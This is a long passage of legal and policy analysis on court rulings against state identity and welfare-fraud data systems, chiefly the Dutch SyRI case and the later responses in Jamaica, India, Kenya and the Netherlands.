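This is a defensible reading of the amendment, whose wording treats everyone alike, but it is less convincing as an account of what the register would do. A neutral rule that requires an identity card passes on any unfairness in how officials issue the card, and that unfairness does more harm with each service linked to the number. The judges could have barred the government from linking services to the number until people without documents had a working way to enrol, which is roughly what their own interim order had done for ten months.

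In 2025 the High Court at Garissa, in Kenya's largely Somali north-east, ruled in favour of Kenyan citizens who had been denied identity cards because their fingerprints matched refugee records. They had registered as refugees, often as children, because refugee camps offered food and other help that their own villages lacked.

The fingerprint system made no error in these cases, since the applicant and the person in the refugee file were the same. Officials wrongly treated the match as proof that the applicant was a foreigner. These citizens needed someone with the authority to decide that they were Kenyan. A more accurate scanner would have flagged more of them, and a more secure database would have protected the records used to deny them identity cards.

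## Judging a model the court cannot inspect: the Dutch SyRI case

Dutch residents whom SyRI had marked as possible fraudsters usually did not know it, unlike the Kenyans turned away in Garissa, who knew that officials were holding a fingerprint match against them. The Dutch government chose not to disclose SyRI's risk model even to the Hague District Court, which therefore had to decide whether SyRI was a justified intrusion into private life without seeing the model.

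### From request to risk report

A SyRI project began when at least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, formed an alliance and asked the minister of social affairs to run the system. Their request had to state the project's aim, the data they would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. Each body checked for itself that its own data were necessary and that any harm to the people concerned was proportionate. The minister was advised by a national steering group that included the ministry, the benefit agencies, the tax administration and the police. The minister announced the start date in the Government Gazette.

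The Benefits Intelligence Agency linked the files and replaced names with codes before the scoring. The state told the court that the model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points, and the less likely an indicator was to occur, the more points it carried. People or addresses that scored below the cut-off were not potential hits.

The papers behind the legislation gave a few examples of what might raise suspicion, such as a bank balance that grew enormously in a year, or several lock-up garages combined with many vehicles registered in a short time. The state added the example of someone who receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple. The government never published the real scores, but suppose that this mismatch scored five points, the garages and vehicles scored four, and the cut-off was eight.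 Someone with both would be a potential hit, while someone with only the mismatch would not.

Analysts at the social affairs inspectorate then reviewed the decoded hits and removed those they could explain. The ministry had four weeks to destroy the data of anyone they dropped. For the rest, it sent risk reports to the agencies in the alliance and, on request, to the police or prosecutors. A report could not justify a penalty by itself, so an agency had to investigate first. The agencies reported back their findings, which the inspectorate could use to adjust the model.

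### What the projects found

Between 2008 and 2014, several agencies carried out 160 joint anti-fraud projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its predecessors. The five projects under the later legislation were in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem and two parts of Rotterdam. In Rotterdam the system flagged 1,263 addresses as suspicious, according to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*.

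The Capelle project left the fullest record. Its final report, *Kwetsbare buurten in Capelle aan den IJssel*, produced by the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), describes a team that started inspections in April 2016 without SyRI's results because the data were late. The team instead used leads from its members' own records and what the report calls "professional intuition" to examine 113 addresses.

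SyRI produced 137 risk reports on individuals in Capelle, which led to a list of 41 addresses. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, gave these figures in written answers to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2018), to correct a widespread mistake. Critics had blamed SyRI because inspectors found no violation at 62 of 113 addresses, but SyRI had not selected those addresses.

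In a third set of answers, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2020), van Ark said that, as far as she could establish, none of SyRI's reports in Capelle had led to an investigation. A draft of the project report had said so, but the final version left it out, and the ministry could not find out why. Buitenweg, the Green Left MP who asked the questions, quoted two official explanations for the lack of investigations. One was that the reports mostly repeated what officials already knew or contained outdated information. The other was that some data fields had been filled in wrongly, which spoiled the data linking.

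The Capelle result reveals little about the model's accuracy, because nobody investigated the model's hits. It does suggest that linking residents' files gave the inspectors little they could use. The municipality ended 15 social assistance payments during the project, but not because of SyRI, if van Ark's account is right. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a Dutch newspaper report from June 2019 that SyRI had not helped detect a single case of fraud anywhere.

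Van Ark also told parliament that the ministry could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure in Capelle because it had destroyed the project data, as the rules required. But the Benefits Intelligence Agency had kept the source files from Capelle and Eindhoven for almost a year and a half too long. Deleting data protects privacy, but nobody can check a model's results afterwards if officials keep no record of how it reached them. When Buitenweg asked for a verifiable log of inputs and outputs, Van Ark replied that the ministry already documented each project's reasons and aims, which is much less.

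### Who could sue

Four of the organisations that sued in March 2018 had standing: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First and an association of independent psychotherapy practices. Dutch law lets an organisation sue on behalf of others if its articles commit it to protecting their interests and it actually does so. The state objected to the psychotherapy group because SyRI could not process medical data. The court admitted the group anyway because other data in the system, such as records of obligations to return to work, might concern patients.

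The judges turned away the National Client Council, a consultative body for benefit recipients, because it was not a legal person. They also turned away two writers, whom Piratenpartij's *SyRI naar de prullenbak verwezen* names as Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa. The writers gave no concrete reason to think SyRI had processed their data, and the mere possibility was not enough.

Few people could have passed that test, because the state did not tell anyone that it had processed their data. A resident of one of the targeted neighbourhoods might have passed, but most people would have had to rely on an organisation, as Kenyans had to rely on the Katiba Institute. The trade union federation FNV joined the case to support the claimants but made no claims of its own.

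The organisations sued in a civil court. Meuwese (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*, calls this a gamble, although a civil court can grant more far-reaching remedies than an administrative court. She describes the case as the first in which a Dutch civil court halted the large-scale use of personal data in a data analysis system.

### Why the state kept the model secret

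In June 2018 Buitenweg and another MP, Verhoeven, asked the government to publish SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods of analysis. They also wanted a technical audit to look for unintended effects such as discrimination. Van Ark advised parliament to vote against both requests. In her letter, Tweede Kamer's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2018), she argued that publication would reveal the authorities' "modus operandi" and let fraudsters adjust their behaviour. She added that a lawsuit was under way and that releasing the information outside the court proceedings was against the state's interests. She refused the audit because of the lawsuit too.

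The state then withheld the information from the court as well. It gave the judges a general description of how the scoring worked, but nothing they could verify.

The worry about fraudsters is partly justified. If people knew that the model ignored bank balances below a certain sum, some would keep their balances just under it. The worry is weaker for indicators that a person cannot change without giving something up. Someone who claims one benefit as a single person and another as half of a couple can remove the mismatch only by dropping one of the claims. The worry is also no reason to have kept an independent expert from examining the model in confidence. The state's wish to win a lawsuit is a poor reason to forgo an audit that could show whether its system discriminates.

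### Deep learning or a simple decision tree

Because of the secrecy, the two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning, a technique in which a computer finds complex patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules that people have written. They cited the advisory division of the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation. The division had said that SyRI was in line with the use of deep learning and self-learning systems, and had warned that an agency relying on such a system cannot properly explain its decisions.

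The government denied that SyRI used deep learning or learned by itself. It said the system only looked for discrepancies between existing records, using a "simple decision tree", and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence.

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Officials can write one by hand, but a computer can also derive one from past cases, so calling a tree simple does not show where its rules came from. The points and cut-off that the state described in court sound more like a scorecard than a tree. A system can combine the two, but the judges could not check whether SyRI did.

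The judges said they could not assess whether the state's account of SyRI was correct. They still accepted, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI did not use deep learning or data mining at the time. They found that the legislation did not allow data to be collected at random, because it listed every permitted category. But they found that it left room for deep learning, because its definition of a risk model did not exclude the technique and the ministry could develop new models.

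It made sense for the court to look at what the legislation allowed, because the claimants were challenging the legislation and the ministry could have changed the model without asking parliament. Some later accounts treat what the legislation allowed as what SyRI actually did. A University of Antwerp summary, for example, describes SyRI as a machine-learning algorithm, but the court did not find that it was one.

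### Why the legislation failed

The claimants won the case, but the court rejected several of their arguments. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. They relied on figures the claimants had not contested, of €153 million for social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion for welfare fraud. The claimants argued that the state could check applications more strictly instead, but they had not shown that this would make SyRI unnecessary.

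They also argued that SyRI had not produced results. The judges replied that Article 8 does not require a state to establish beforehand that a measure is effective. This was generous, because SyRI and its predecessors had been running for years and the state should have had results to show.

The legislation failed when the judges weighed its benefits against the intrusion. They drew on *Marper*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology has a "special responsibility" to strike the right balance. Although the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer, the Hague judges thought it had the same responsibility because it is hard for people to tell how a system like SyRI affects their private lives.

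The SyRI legislation did not explain which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate tested it. The state said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that its indicators had worked in practice, but it produced nothing to support this.

Such evidence would have mattered a great deal. Suppose 200 of 10,000 households are committing fraud, and a model flags 160 of them, along with 490 (5%) of the honest households. About three out of four flagged households have then done nothing wrong. Giving more points to rarer indicators does not solve this problem, because an indicator can be equally rare among honest and dishonest people. The court had no figures for calculating SyRI's error rate.

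The ministry had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, but nobody had to tell residents individually. Municipalities could send letters, and in May 2016 Capelle wrote to everyone in the project area to explain the project's purpose and when inspections would take place. Residents had the right to ask about a risk report afterwards, but this was little help to someone who had no reason to suspect that one existed.

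The judges held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no penalty followed, because several agencies could use it and the police could ask for it. The judges could not see how anyone could defend themselves against a report without knowing how the model had produced it. Human Rights Watch (2020) made the same point when it welcomed the ruling. The judges also thought that people with no risk report were entitled to keep track of their data.

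The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use. Each agency checked only whether its own files were necessary, and no one independent reviewed the combined data beforehand. Such a review matters because files that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together, as water bills and benefit records could in the Waterproof project.

The steering group did not fill this gap, because its advice was not binding and its members came from the agencies that wanted to catch fraudsters. The inspectorate sat on the steering group, could take part in projects and made the final selection of people to report. The state had carried out a single data protection impact assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied. It did not explain why it could not assess each project separately, even though there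 had been only five.

### Poor districts and the risk of bias

At the October 2019 hearing, the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had sent the court an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) because of this targeting. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019) was written by the director of a New York University project that worked with him on the brief.

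According to the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state*, Alston compared SyRI to fraud inspectors who knock on every door in an area and look at everyone's records. The comparison partly overstates the intrusion, because an inspector knows whose records they are reading, whereas SyRI kept people's names in code unless the model flagged them. It also understates the intrusion in one respect, since people would notice an inspector at the door but not SyRI checking their records.

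The claimants argued that this targeting would be self-confirming. If two districts have the same rate of fraud and inspectors search only the poorer one, all the fraud they find will be there, which then seems to justify searching it again. SyRI could have made this worse, because the inspectorate was supposed to use the results of earlier projects to improve the model. People without a risk report would also be harmed, because they would live in a neighbourhood with a reputation for fraud.

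The Capelle report shows that the choice of district was closely tied to the people living there. It lists the groups the project focused on, including single-parent families, migrant workers and people with debts. The list shows why someone outside the government needed to check whether the risk model gave points for being a single parent or a migrant, though it does not prove that the model did.

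The judges held that using SyRI only in poor districts did not necessarily violate Article 8. But given the amount of data and the use of risk profiles, they saw a real risk that the system would make connections based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. Because they could not see the model, they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk. Analysts checked each hit, but this did not reassure the judges because the way the analysts made their final selection was also secret.

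### What the court ordered

The court granted much less than the claimants had asked for. It ruled that section 65 of the Act, the legal basis for SyRI, and the chapter of the accompanying decree that set out the details had no binding effect.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deprive the SyRI provisions of binding effect | Granted for the four organisations and those they represent | Breach of Article 8 |
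| Do the same to section 64, on data exchange between agencies | Refused | Not in breach when considered separately |
| Declare the processing of data in SyRI unlawful | Refused | No separate interest once the provisions had lost their effect |
| Publish the risk models used in Eindhoven and Capelle | Refused | Claimants could use an administrative procedure, and the breach did not create a duty to disclose |
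| Destroy all personal data collected for SyRI | Refused | Too general, and dependent on individual circumstances |
| Ban the processing of the two writers' data | Not considered | The writers had no standing |

The ruling stopped SyRI in practice, because the ministry could not run it without a legal basis, but the order itself does not prohibit anything. Many reports nevertheless described it as an order to halt SyRI. In a statement reprinted in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Alston said that the court had ordered an immediate halt. The judges said that using risk profiles to supervise benefits was not in itself contrary to Article 8. They distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which another court had allowed agencies to match a limited set of data using profiles based on objective criteria.

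The judges also left open several questions of data protection law. The main one concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The claimants said a risk report was such a decision because the analysts merely removed false positives. The state denied this and said it met the conditions for an exception anyway. The court accepted that a report had a significant effect, but did not decide whether it counted as an automated decision. It also did not rule on the other GDPR articles the claimants cited, or on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

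### Whether the court should have gone further

Campaigners and many scholars welcomed the ruling. Alston called it a strong precedent and one of the first times any court had relied on human rights to stop a welfare authority from using such technology. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* predicted that it would have influence well beyond the Netherlands. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021) are more restrained. They think the ruling confirms the importance of transparency, but that it had limited immediate effects and settles little about automated fraud detection in general.

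Appelman and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism. They regard transparency as mainly a precondition for the real question, which is whether the state may treat people as possible fraudsters in this way at all. They also object that the court turned discrimination into a matter of procedure. If the only problem is that judges cannot check for bias, a government might think publishing the indicators solves it, even if it still searches only poor neighbourhoods. *The Dutch SyRI Case*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, points out that the case was also about social security and the stigma of living on benefits.

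The judges never tested the model, so they did not establish that SyRI was biased or inaccurate. The claimants only had to show that it intruded on private life, which the state conceded. The legislation then had to contain enough safeguards to justify the intrusion. If the judges had required proof of bias, the state could have won by hiding the evidence. They instead counted the secrecy against the state, much as Chief Justice Sykes had done with the Jamaican government's missing evidence.

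The drawback of this approach is that a state can choose to lose the case rather than reveal its model, and the people it scored will never find out why they got those scores. The court's refusal to order disclosure made this easier. Appelman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that SyRI's indicators and thresholds were still unknown.

The judges also left states a lawful way to keep a model secret, because they objected to the lack of insight into SyRI "or at least" to the lack of other safeguards that could make up for it. Appelman and colleagues worry that this lends secrecy some legitimacy. Secrecy with such safeguards is a reasonable compromise for a few thresholds that people could exploit, provided an independent body can examine the whole model. It would not be enough for someone facing an investigation, who needs to know which facts counted against them to correct a mistake.

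Another criticism is that the court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough for people to foresee how the state would use its powers, as Article 8 requires. The judges left this question open because the legislation failed the "necessary in a democratic society" test anyway. They had strong reasons to answer it. Rachovitsa and Johann argue in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI* that digital welfare systems are likely to fall short of basic requirements of legality. With a ruling, parliament would also have known how much of a risk model it has to put into law.

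Appelman and colleagues also think the court mixed two legal systems by using GDPR principles to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. The GDPR is European Union law, while the Convention belongs to the separate Council of Europe. They suggest that the court could have applied the GDPR directly, though it might then have had to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In the judges' defence, both sides had argued the case on the assumption that the legislation had to respect the GDPR principles.

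According to Meuwese, the court left much undecided because SyRI overstepped the limits of privacy so clearly that the judges could reject it without saying what a lawful system would look like. She adds that neither house of the Dutch parliament had debated the substance of the SyRI bill, despite the Council of State's warnings, so nobody had properly considered that question beforehand.

An appeal might have produced clearer limits, which Meuwese sees as a reason for the government not to risk one. Van Ark announced in April 2020 that the government would not appeal. In her letter, Tweede Kamer's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2020), she gave a different reason, saying that SyRI had not proved itself as an efficient and effective way to fight fraud. No projects were running, and no agency had asked for a new one in some time. She wanted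 to develop a replacement.

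## What governments did after the rulings

Most of what the courts stopped or cut back later returned in some form. India's government let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again five months after the ruling. Kenya's government introduced a new card about two years after the High Court blocked the old one, and Jamaica's parliament passed a new act two years and seven months after the court struck down the first. The Dutch government did not appeal the SyRI ruling or revive the system under that name, but public bodies kept linking files and scoring people by other means.

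### Jamaica's second act

The Jamaican government had no data to delete after the ruling, because nobody had enrolled. In 2024 the identity project was still funded by the government and the Inter-American Development Bank and was due to end in February 2026, according to Jamaica Observer (2024). Officials had started reorganising the civil registry and buying systems before Parliament had considered the new law, and thirteen organisations objected to this in a joint submission, NIDS Focus (2021).

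Jamaica's Parliament took longer over the second law than over the first. The cabinet approved a policy of voluntary enrolment in April 2020, and the government tabled a bill that December (Office of the Prime Minister, *Government Tables New NIDS and Registration Act*, 2020). A joint committee met 31 times to consider the bill, according to the Parliament of Jamaica. The lower house passed it on 13 October 2021 and the Senate on 19 November (Old Harbour News, *Senate passes new national identification bill*, 2021).

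The table compares the 2017 Act with the replacement as it stood before Parliament in August 2021.

| Issue | 2017 Act | 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Compulsory, with prosecution for refusing | Voluntary, and a person can cancel in writing |
| Children | Compulsory, with no right to leave | A parent or guardian may apply |
| Biometric data | Face, fingerprints, eye colour and signature, with iris or retina scans, vein patterns and blood type also allowed | Face, fingerprints or a substitute, and an adult's signature |
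| Showing the number or card | Public bodies had to demand it | Holder may use the card, and whoever receives it must accept it as sufficient |
| Use of the database | Verification for outsiders, and statistics | Enrolment, storage, issuing numbers and cards, and verification |
| Oversight | The authority's own board | An inspectorate whose directions the authority must follow, and an appeal tribunal |
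| Breaking into the database | Up to 25 years in prison | Up to 25 years in prison |

Almost every change in the Parliament of Jamaica's text addresses an objection in Chief Justice Sykes's judgment. People whose fingerprints cannot be taken have an alternative, and a higher official or body can give the authority orders. The text also requires the authority to tell people when they enrol that enrolment is voluntary.

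The authority would still collect more biographical information than the 2020 policy had proposed. The policy had named four items: name, date of birth, address and marital status. NIDS Focus pointed out that the bill listed twelve, including occupation and the names of a person's parents and spouse. The August text let applicants leave out their occupation and their parents' names, but the authority had to reject applicants who had a spouse and did not name them. A spouse's name may help a bank that has to know its customers, but it is much less useful for establishing who someone is. The organisations wanted such details to be optional.

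The authority could also ask for seven existing reference numbers, including those for tax, passports, voting and a welfare programme. Sykes had feared that one number would connect all government databases, and a register holding everyone's other numbers would make them easy to connect. The register would contain the data needed for profiling, so under the new text people's protection from it depends on the limits on how officials use the database.

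When someone cancels her enrolment, the authority must stop processing her information but may keep it to comply with the act's disclosure rules or for certain purposes in the data protection law. If she enrols again, she gets the same number. Voluntary members also take on duties backed by criminal law, such as reporting a lost card.

### A card with few holders

The Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026) put enrolment in April 2026 at about 2,300, against a target of 100,000. The programme had a budget of J$1.86 billion, or about US$12 million.

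The card's main problem was that people had little use for it. By July 2026, after the central bank issued guidance on 17 June, all ten members of the Jamaica Bankers Association accepted it alongside passports, driving licences and voter cards. The association's chief executive, Barbara Hume, said that a customer opening a low-risk account, such as one for receiving a salary, needed one government photo ID and a taxpayer number. Banks could ask for more when a customer moved large sums. This seems to conflict with the August 2021 text, which bars anyone shown the card from demanding additional proof of identity, although banks can still ask where money came from.

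The government had also told public bodies to accept the card. But Jamaicans who already had a passport or a licence gained nothing at the bank by enrolling. Warren Vernon, who runs the registration authority, said in early 2026 that the agency "must now also move to implement more use cases", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *NIRA moving to accelerate nationwide expansion of national ID enrolment* (2026). In Vernon's view, people had no excuse for not enrolling, since the card was free and they could apply online.

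### Registration for hurricane relief

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Within two weeks the labour ministry denied rumours that people needed identification to collect food and hygiene packages (Jamaica Gleaner, *Gov’t dismisses rumours of ID requirement for hurricane relief*, 2025). The minister, Pearnel Charles Jr., said it was ministry policy that nobody would go without a benefit for lack of documents (Our Today, *‘No ID required for hurricane relief support’*, 2025).

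The rule for house-repair grants was stricter. Jamaica Observer (2026) reported that in April 2026 claimants could collect a grant with any valid government identification, such as a passport, driving licence or voter's card.

By late November the government was requiring registration with NIDS. *RELIEF LAWSUIT* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Shuttleworth, a pastor, asked the Supreme Court of Jamaica to declare that decision illegal and quash it. His case is the narrower kind of judicial review, which challenges an official decision, whereas Julian Robinson had challenged an Act.

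Prime Minister Andrew Holness said the requirement was meant to prevent fraud and stop people from receiving the same help twice. He had already made a related argument about speed after a hurricane in 2024, when he looked forward to the day a victim could show one card and no official would have to ask for her tax number or her mother's name (Jamaica Gleaner (2024)). He also said that many Jamaicans have no working bank account, so the state cannot easily send them money (Office of the Prime Minister, *Speech by the Prime Minister*).

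A single number makes duplicate claims easier to detect than the documents accepted in April did. Someone could claim once with a passport and again with a licence, and a clerk who saw only one of them might not notice. But the government had another way to detect duplicates. Officials had assessed about 118,000 people after the hurricane, and a second claim for the same roof should show up in those records. Holness himself had called the existing checks on tax numbers robust, and said they had helped cut the time needed to distribute relief from eight weeks, after an earlier hurricane, to about four.

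Gavin Myers, who heads the watchdog National Integrity Action, objected that strict identification after a disaster slows relief and discourages people from taking part. His point about speed applies best to food and water in the first weeks, and less well to building grants a year later. RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief* also quotes him as calling NIDS "another layer of a problem". This criticism is stronger, because the auditor general had found weaknesses in how the disaster agency accounted for donated money and supplies, and two of its staff had resigned during an investigation. Fingerprinting recipients will not recover supplies that go missing from a warehouse, as the case of the Jharkhand shopkeepers had shown.

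The requirement could affect tens of thousands of people. Holness said in November that 106,000 people needed help and close to 50,000 had received grants of between J$75,000 and J$500,000, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness weighs public access to hurricane grant records* (2026). That left about 56,000 waiting, many times the number enrolled in April. Holness expected to pay out 90% of the grants by 20 December and the rest by mid-January. Unless the court quickly issues an interim order, most of these people may have registered or gone without a grant before the judges rule. If they register and Shuttleworth then wins, they can cancel their enrolment, but the authority may be entitled to keep some of their data.

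Even the 2017 Act's requirement that people show their numbers made an exception for disasters and public emergencies. The government might reply that a repair grant paid a year later is ordinary spending, not emergency aid. It will still have to explain why the three documents it accepted in April are no longer enough, and what legal power allows it to require a system that Parliament made voluntary.

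### India's amendments

The Indian government had less to rebuild because the Supreme Court had left the welfare system, the database and the contracts behind it in place. It responded quickly to the parts of the case it had lost, issuing an ordinance, a temporary law made while Parliament is not sitting, in March 2019. Parliament replaced the ordinance in July with the Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act.

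The majority had voided the compulsory links to bank accounts and phone numbers. The amendment lets banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar if the customer chooses it over other proof of identity, but they may not turn away customers without an Aadhaar number. Parliament also removed what remained of section 57, let children leave the system within six months of turning 18, allowed victims of data misuse to complain to a court themselves, and created civil penalties of up to 10 million rupees.

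Parliament made only the minimum change to the rules on disclosure for national security. The court's majority had wanted someone more senior than a joint secretary to approve disclosure, preferably along with a judge. Parliament gave the power to a secretary, a more senior official, but did not require a judge.

Wider use by private companies took longer to return. In January 2025 the government changed its rules so that companies can apply, through a ministry, to check people's Aadhaar numbers for purposes such as innovation or "ease of living". The majority had objected to companies and customers agreeing on such checks by contract. The new rules are really different because a company must justify its purpose to an official, who has to approve it. The person must also consent. But "ease of living" could describe nearly any commercial service, so the official has little reason under the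 rules to refuse.

In August 2023, almost five years after the judgment, India enacted the data protection law that Justice Sikri had urged. The government published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months before most of their duties began. The law also lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Aadhaar grew throughout this period, and the agency that runs it recorded more than 27 billion authentications in the year to March 2025, or about 74 million a day.

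The judgment left the existing enrolment records in place. It also did not require phone companies to delete the data they had collected, although Justice Chandrachud had wanted it to. By 2019 those companies could lawfully ask for Aadhaar again.

### Kenya's second card

By its own count, Kenya's government registered roughly 37 million people for Huduma Namba in 2019. Neither High Court ruling required it to delete their data. The project had allegedly cost ten billion shillings, and most of the people registered never had any use for their number.

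William Ruto's government designed Maisha Namba to avoid another mass enrolment. Children get a number at birth, which they use at school and in health care and keep as their identity card number at 18. A master population register combines records that agencies already hold. Adults get a chip card that expires after ten years and a digital version for a phone. Officials put the cost at about one billion shillings when they launched the scheme in 2023.

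The cheaper design also avoided some of the trouble caused by the 2019 drive, because officials did not set up desks across the country and ask everyone for fingerprints at once. It otherwise resembles the plan that the High Court conditionally allowed in 2020, with one lifelong number, one register and one card, and it does not reintroduce DNA or GPS coordinates.

The card spread as people turned 18 or replaced lost cards. The court-ordered halt ended in August 2024, according to *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026). The 1.7 million figure counts cards in people's hands, so it is not directly comparable with the 37 million for Huduma, the first scheme, which counts people who gave their data, mostly in a few weeks. The Maisha total will keep rising without any new government decision, because every 18-year-old needs a card.

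### Dutch scoring without SyRI

SyRI's risk reports expired after two years, so if the ministry followed its own rules, it destroyed the last of them not long after the ruling. The Hague District Court had refused to order their destruction. But linking files to look for suspicious households had never depended on SyRI alone.

In December 2020, ten months after the judgment, the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a bill on data sharing between public bodies and, in some cases, private ones. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". The Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it, warning of Kafkaesque situations for large numbers of people. The Senate approved the bill in June 2024, and it came into force in 2025 as the Data Processing by Partnerships Act.

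The nickname is partly fair, because the act lets partnerships combine and analyse files from several bodies, as SyRI did, and someone whose name comes up may have trouble finding out why. But the act covers four named partnerships, whereas SyRI's legislation allowed almost any group of agencies to start a project in almost any neighbourhood. The four partnerships mainly deal with organised crime, money laundering, unexplained wealth and people with complex care and safety problems, and the act gives each one a committee to advise on whether its processing is lawful.

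In December 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that Dutch authorities had also quietly kept using a slightly adapted version of SyRI to check benefit claimants in poor neighbourhoods. If that is right, the ruling removed one system's legal basis, but officials carried on much of the work under more general powers that the court had left in place. The judges had distinguished SyRI from more limited data matching, so officials who wanted to continue knew roughly how much of the system they would have to cut.

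Rotterdam stopped using SyRI in 2019 but already had its own model, which ranked about 30,000 people on social assistance by their estimated risk of fraud. The city suspended the model in 2021, after its own audit office criticised it. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and its training data and tested them. They found that the 315 inputs included a claimant's sex, age, language skills and family situation, and that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. The Hague District Court had been unable to examine SyRI in this way.

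The agency that pays Dutch student grants used a risk profile to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. It kept using the profile until 2023, three years after the SyRI judgment. In 2024 the government admitted that the profile had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, a pattern journalists had already exposed. It set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 of these students.

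Amsterdam tried to build a model that met the objections. It chose a simple design with 15 characteristics and left out nationality. It also published its work, paid for an outside review and consulted a council of benefit recipients, which opposed the model. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw followed the project. In a 2023 trial on about 1,600 applications, the model did no better than caseworkers at finding problems, and a correction for bias against migrants had produced new bias against Dutch nationals and women. The city dropped the model that November, after spending about half a million euros.

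Amsterdam's officials took the steps before deployment that the court had faulted the state for omitting, and abandoned their algorithm as a result. The ruling was only partly responsible. The childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had brought down the national government in January 2021 and made Dutch officials wary of risk models.

### Whether voluntary systems stay voluntary

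NIDS Focus warned in 2021 that Jamaica's card could become "de facto" mandatory if people needed it for basic goods and services. This happened within about five years, when the government required the card for relief. Aadhaar had also become mandatory in practice before the Indian judgment, and remained so afterwards.

India's government has made Aadhaar hard to avoid through measures that don't deny anyone food. Tax accounts became inoperative if their holders had not linked their Aadhaar numbers by mid-2023, which the majority's ruling permitted. Since July 2025, travellers have needed an Aadhaar check to book the quota of train tickets that goes on sale the day before departure. People without Aadhaar can still travel, but they have to plan further ahead. This requirement is harder to challenge in court than a rule about rations, because nobody has a right to a last-minute train ticket.

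The pressure to enroll has a different source in each country. In Jamaica, where few people have enrolled, officials need to give the rest a reason to join, and the quickest way is to link the number to money. Nearly everyone in India has enrolled, so keeping other documents in use costs the agency money to serve a small minority. In Kenya, the state issues 18-year-olds no other identity card.

A legislature can reduce the pressure to use a voluntary identity card by giving people a right to prove their identity in other ways. India's amendment does this for banking and phone services. Jamaica's August 2021 text requires everyone to accept the national card from a person who has one, but that clause alone does not help a person who offers a passport instead. Sykes had wanted the law to let people use any reliable proof of identity. A voluntary act without such a rule removes the threat of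 prosecution, but service providers can still insist on the card, which is how most people would have felt the pressure anyway.

### Delay or better design

The table shows what each ruling removed that had not returned by late 2026, and what came back.

| Country | What stayed out | What returned | Time from ruling to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Duty to enrol, prosecution for refusing, iris, vein and blood-type data | Number, card and register; later a registration condition for hurricane relief | 2 years 7 months; over 7 years for relief |
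| India | Compulsory bank and phone links, private use by contract alone | Optional use by banks and phone companies; wider private use with official approval | 5 months; 6 years 4 months for wider use |
| Kenya | DNA and GPS data, Huduma Card | Lifelong number, population register and chip card | About 2 years after the 2021 ruling |
| Netherlands | SyRI's own legal basis | Reported neighbourhood checks; a new law on data partnerships | Under 3 years; about 5 years for the new law |

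A sceptic could argue that the rulings only delayed governments, which had to redraft their laws and accept a few losses they could bear. All four states still run large systems of personal data, and each uses a lifelong personal number in welfare, banking or both. Kenya offers the strongest evidence for this view, since officials launched Maisha Namba with the same omission that had stopped the Huduma Card.

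Sykes had said that a legislature that loses in court can pass a better law, as Jamaica's later did, so he would have expected the systems to return. The Jamaican government probably would not have made enrolment voluntary without the ruling, because it had defended compulsory enrolment in court. India's amendments on children, victims' complaints and disclosure follow the judgment so closely that they almost certainly came from it.

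The delay in Jamaica was useful because it allowed data protection law to take effect before many people had a card. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2020, and most of it came into force in December 2023. If the first identity Act had survived, officials could have been collecting fingerprints for years without those protections. But the delay also hurt Jamaicans who had no identity document, a concern the government was right to raise in 2018. They went several more years without an easy way to get one, and some of them will have missed jobs or had trouble claiming relief.

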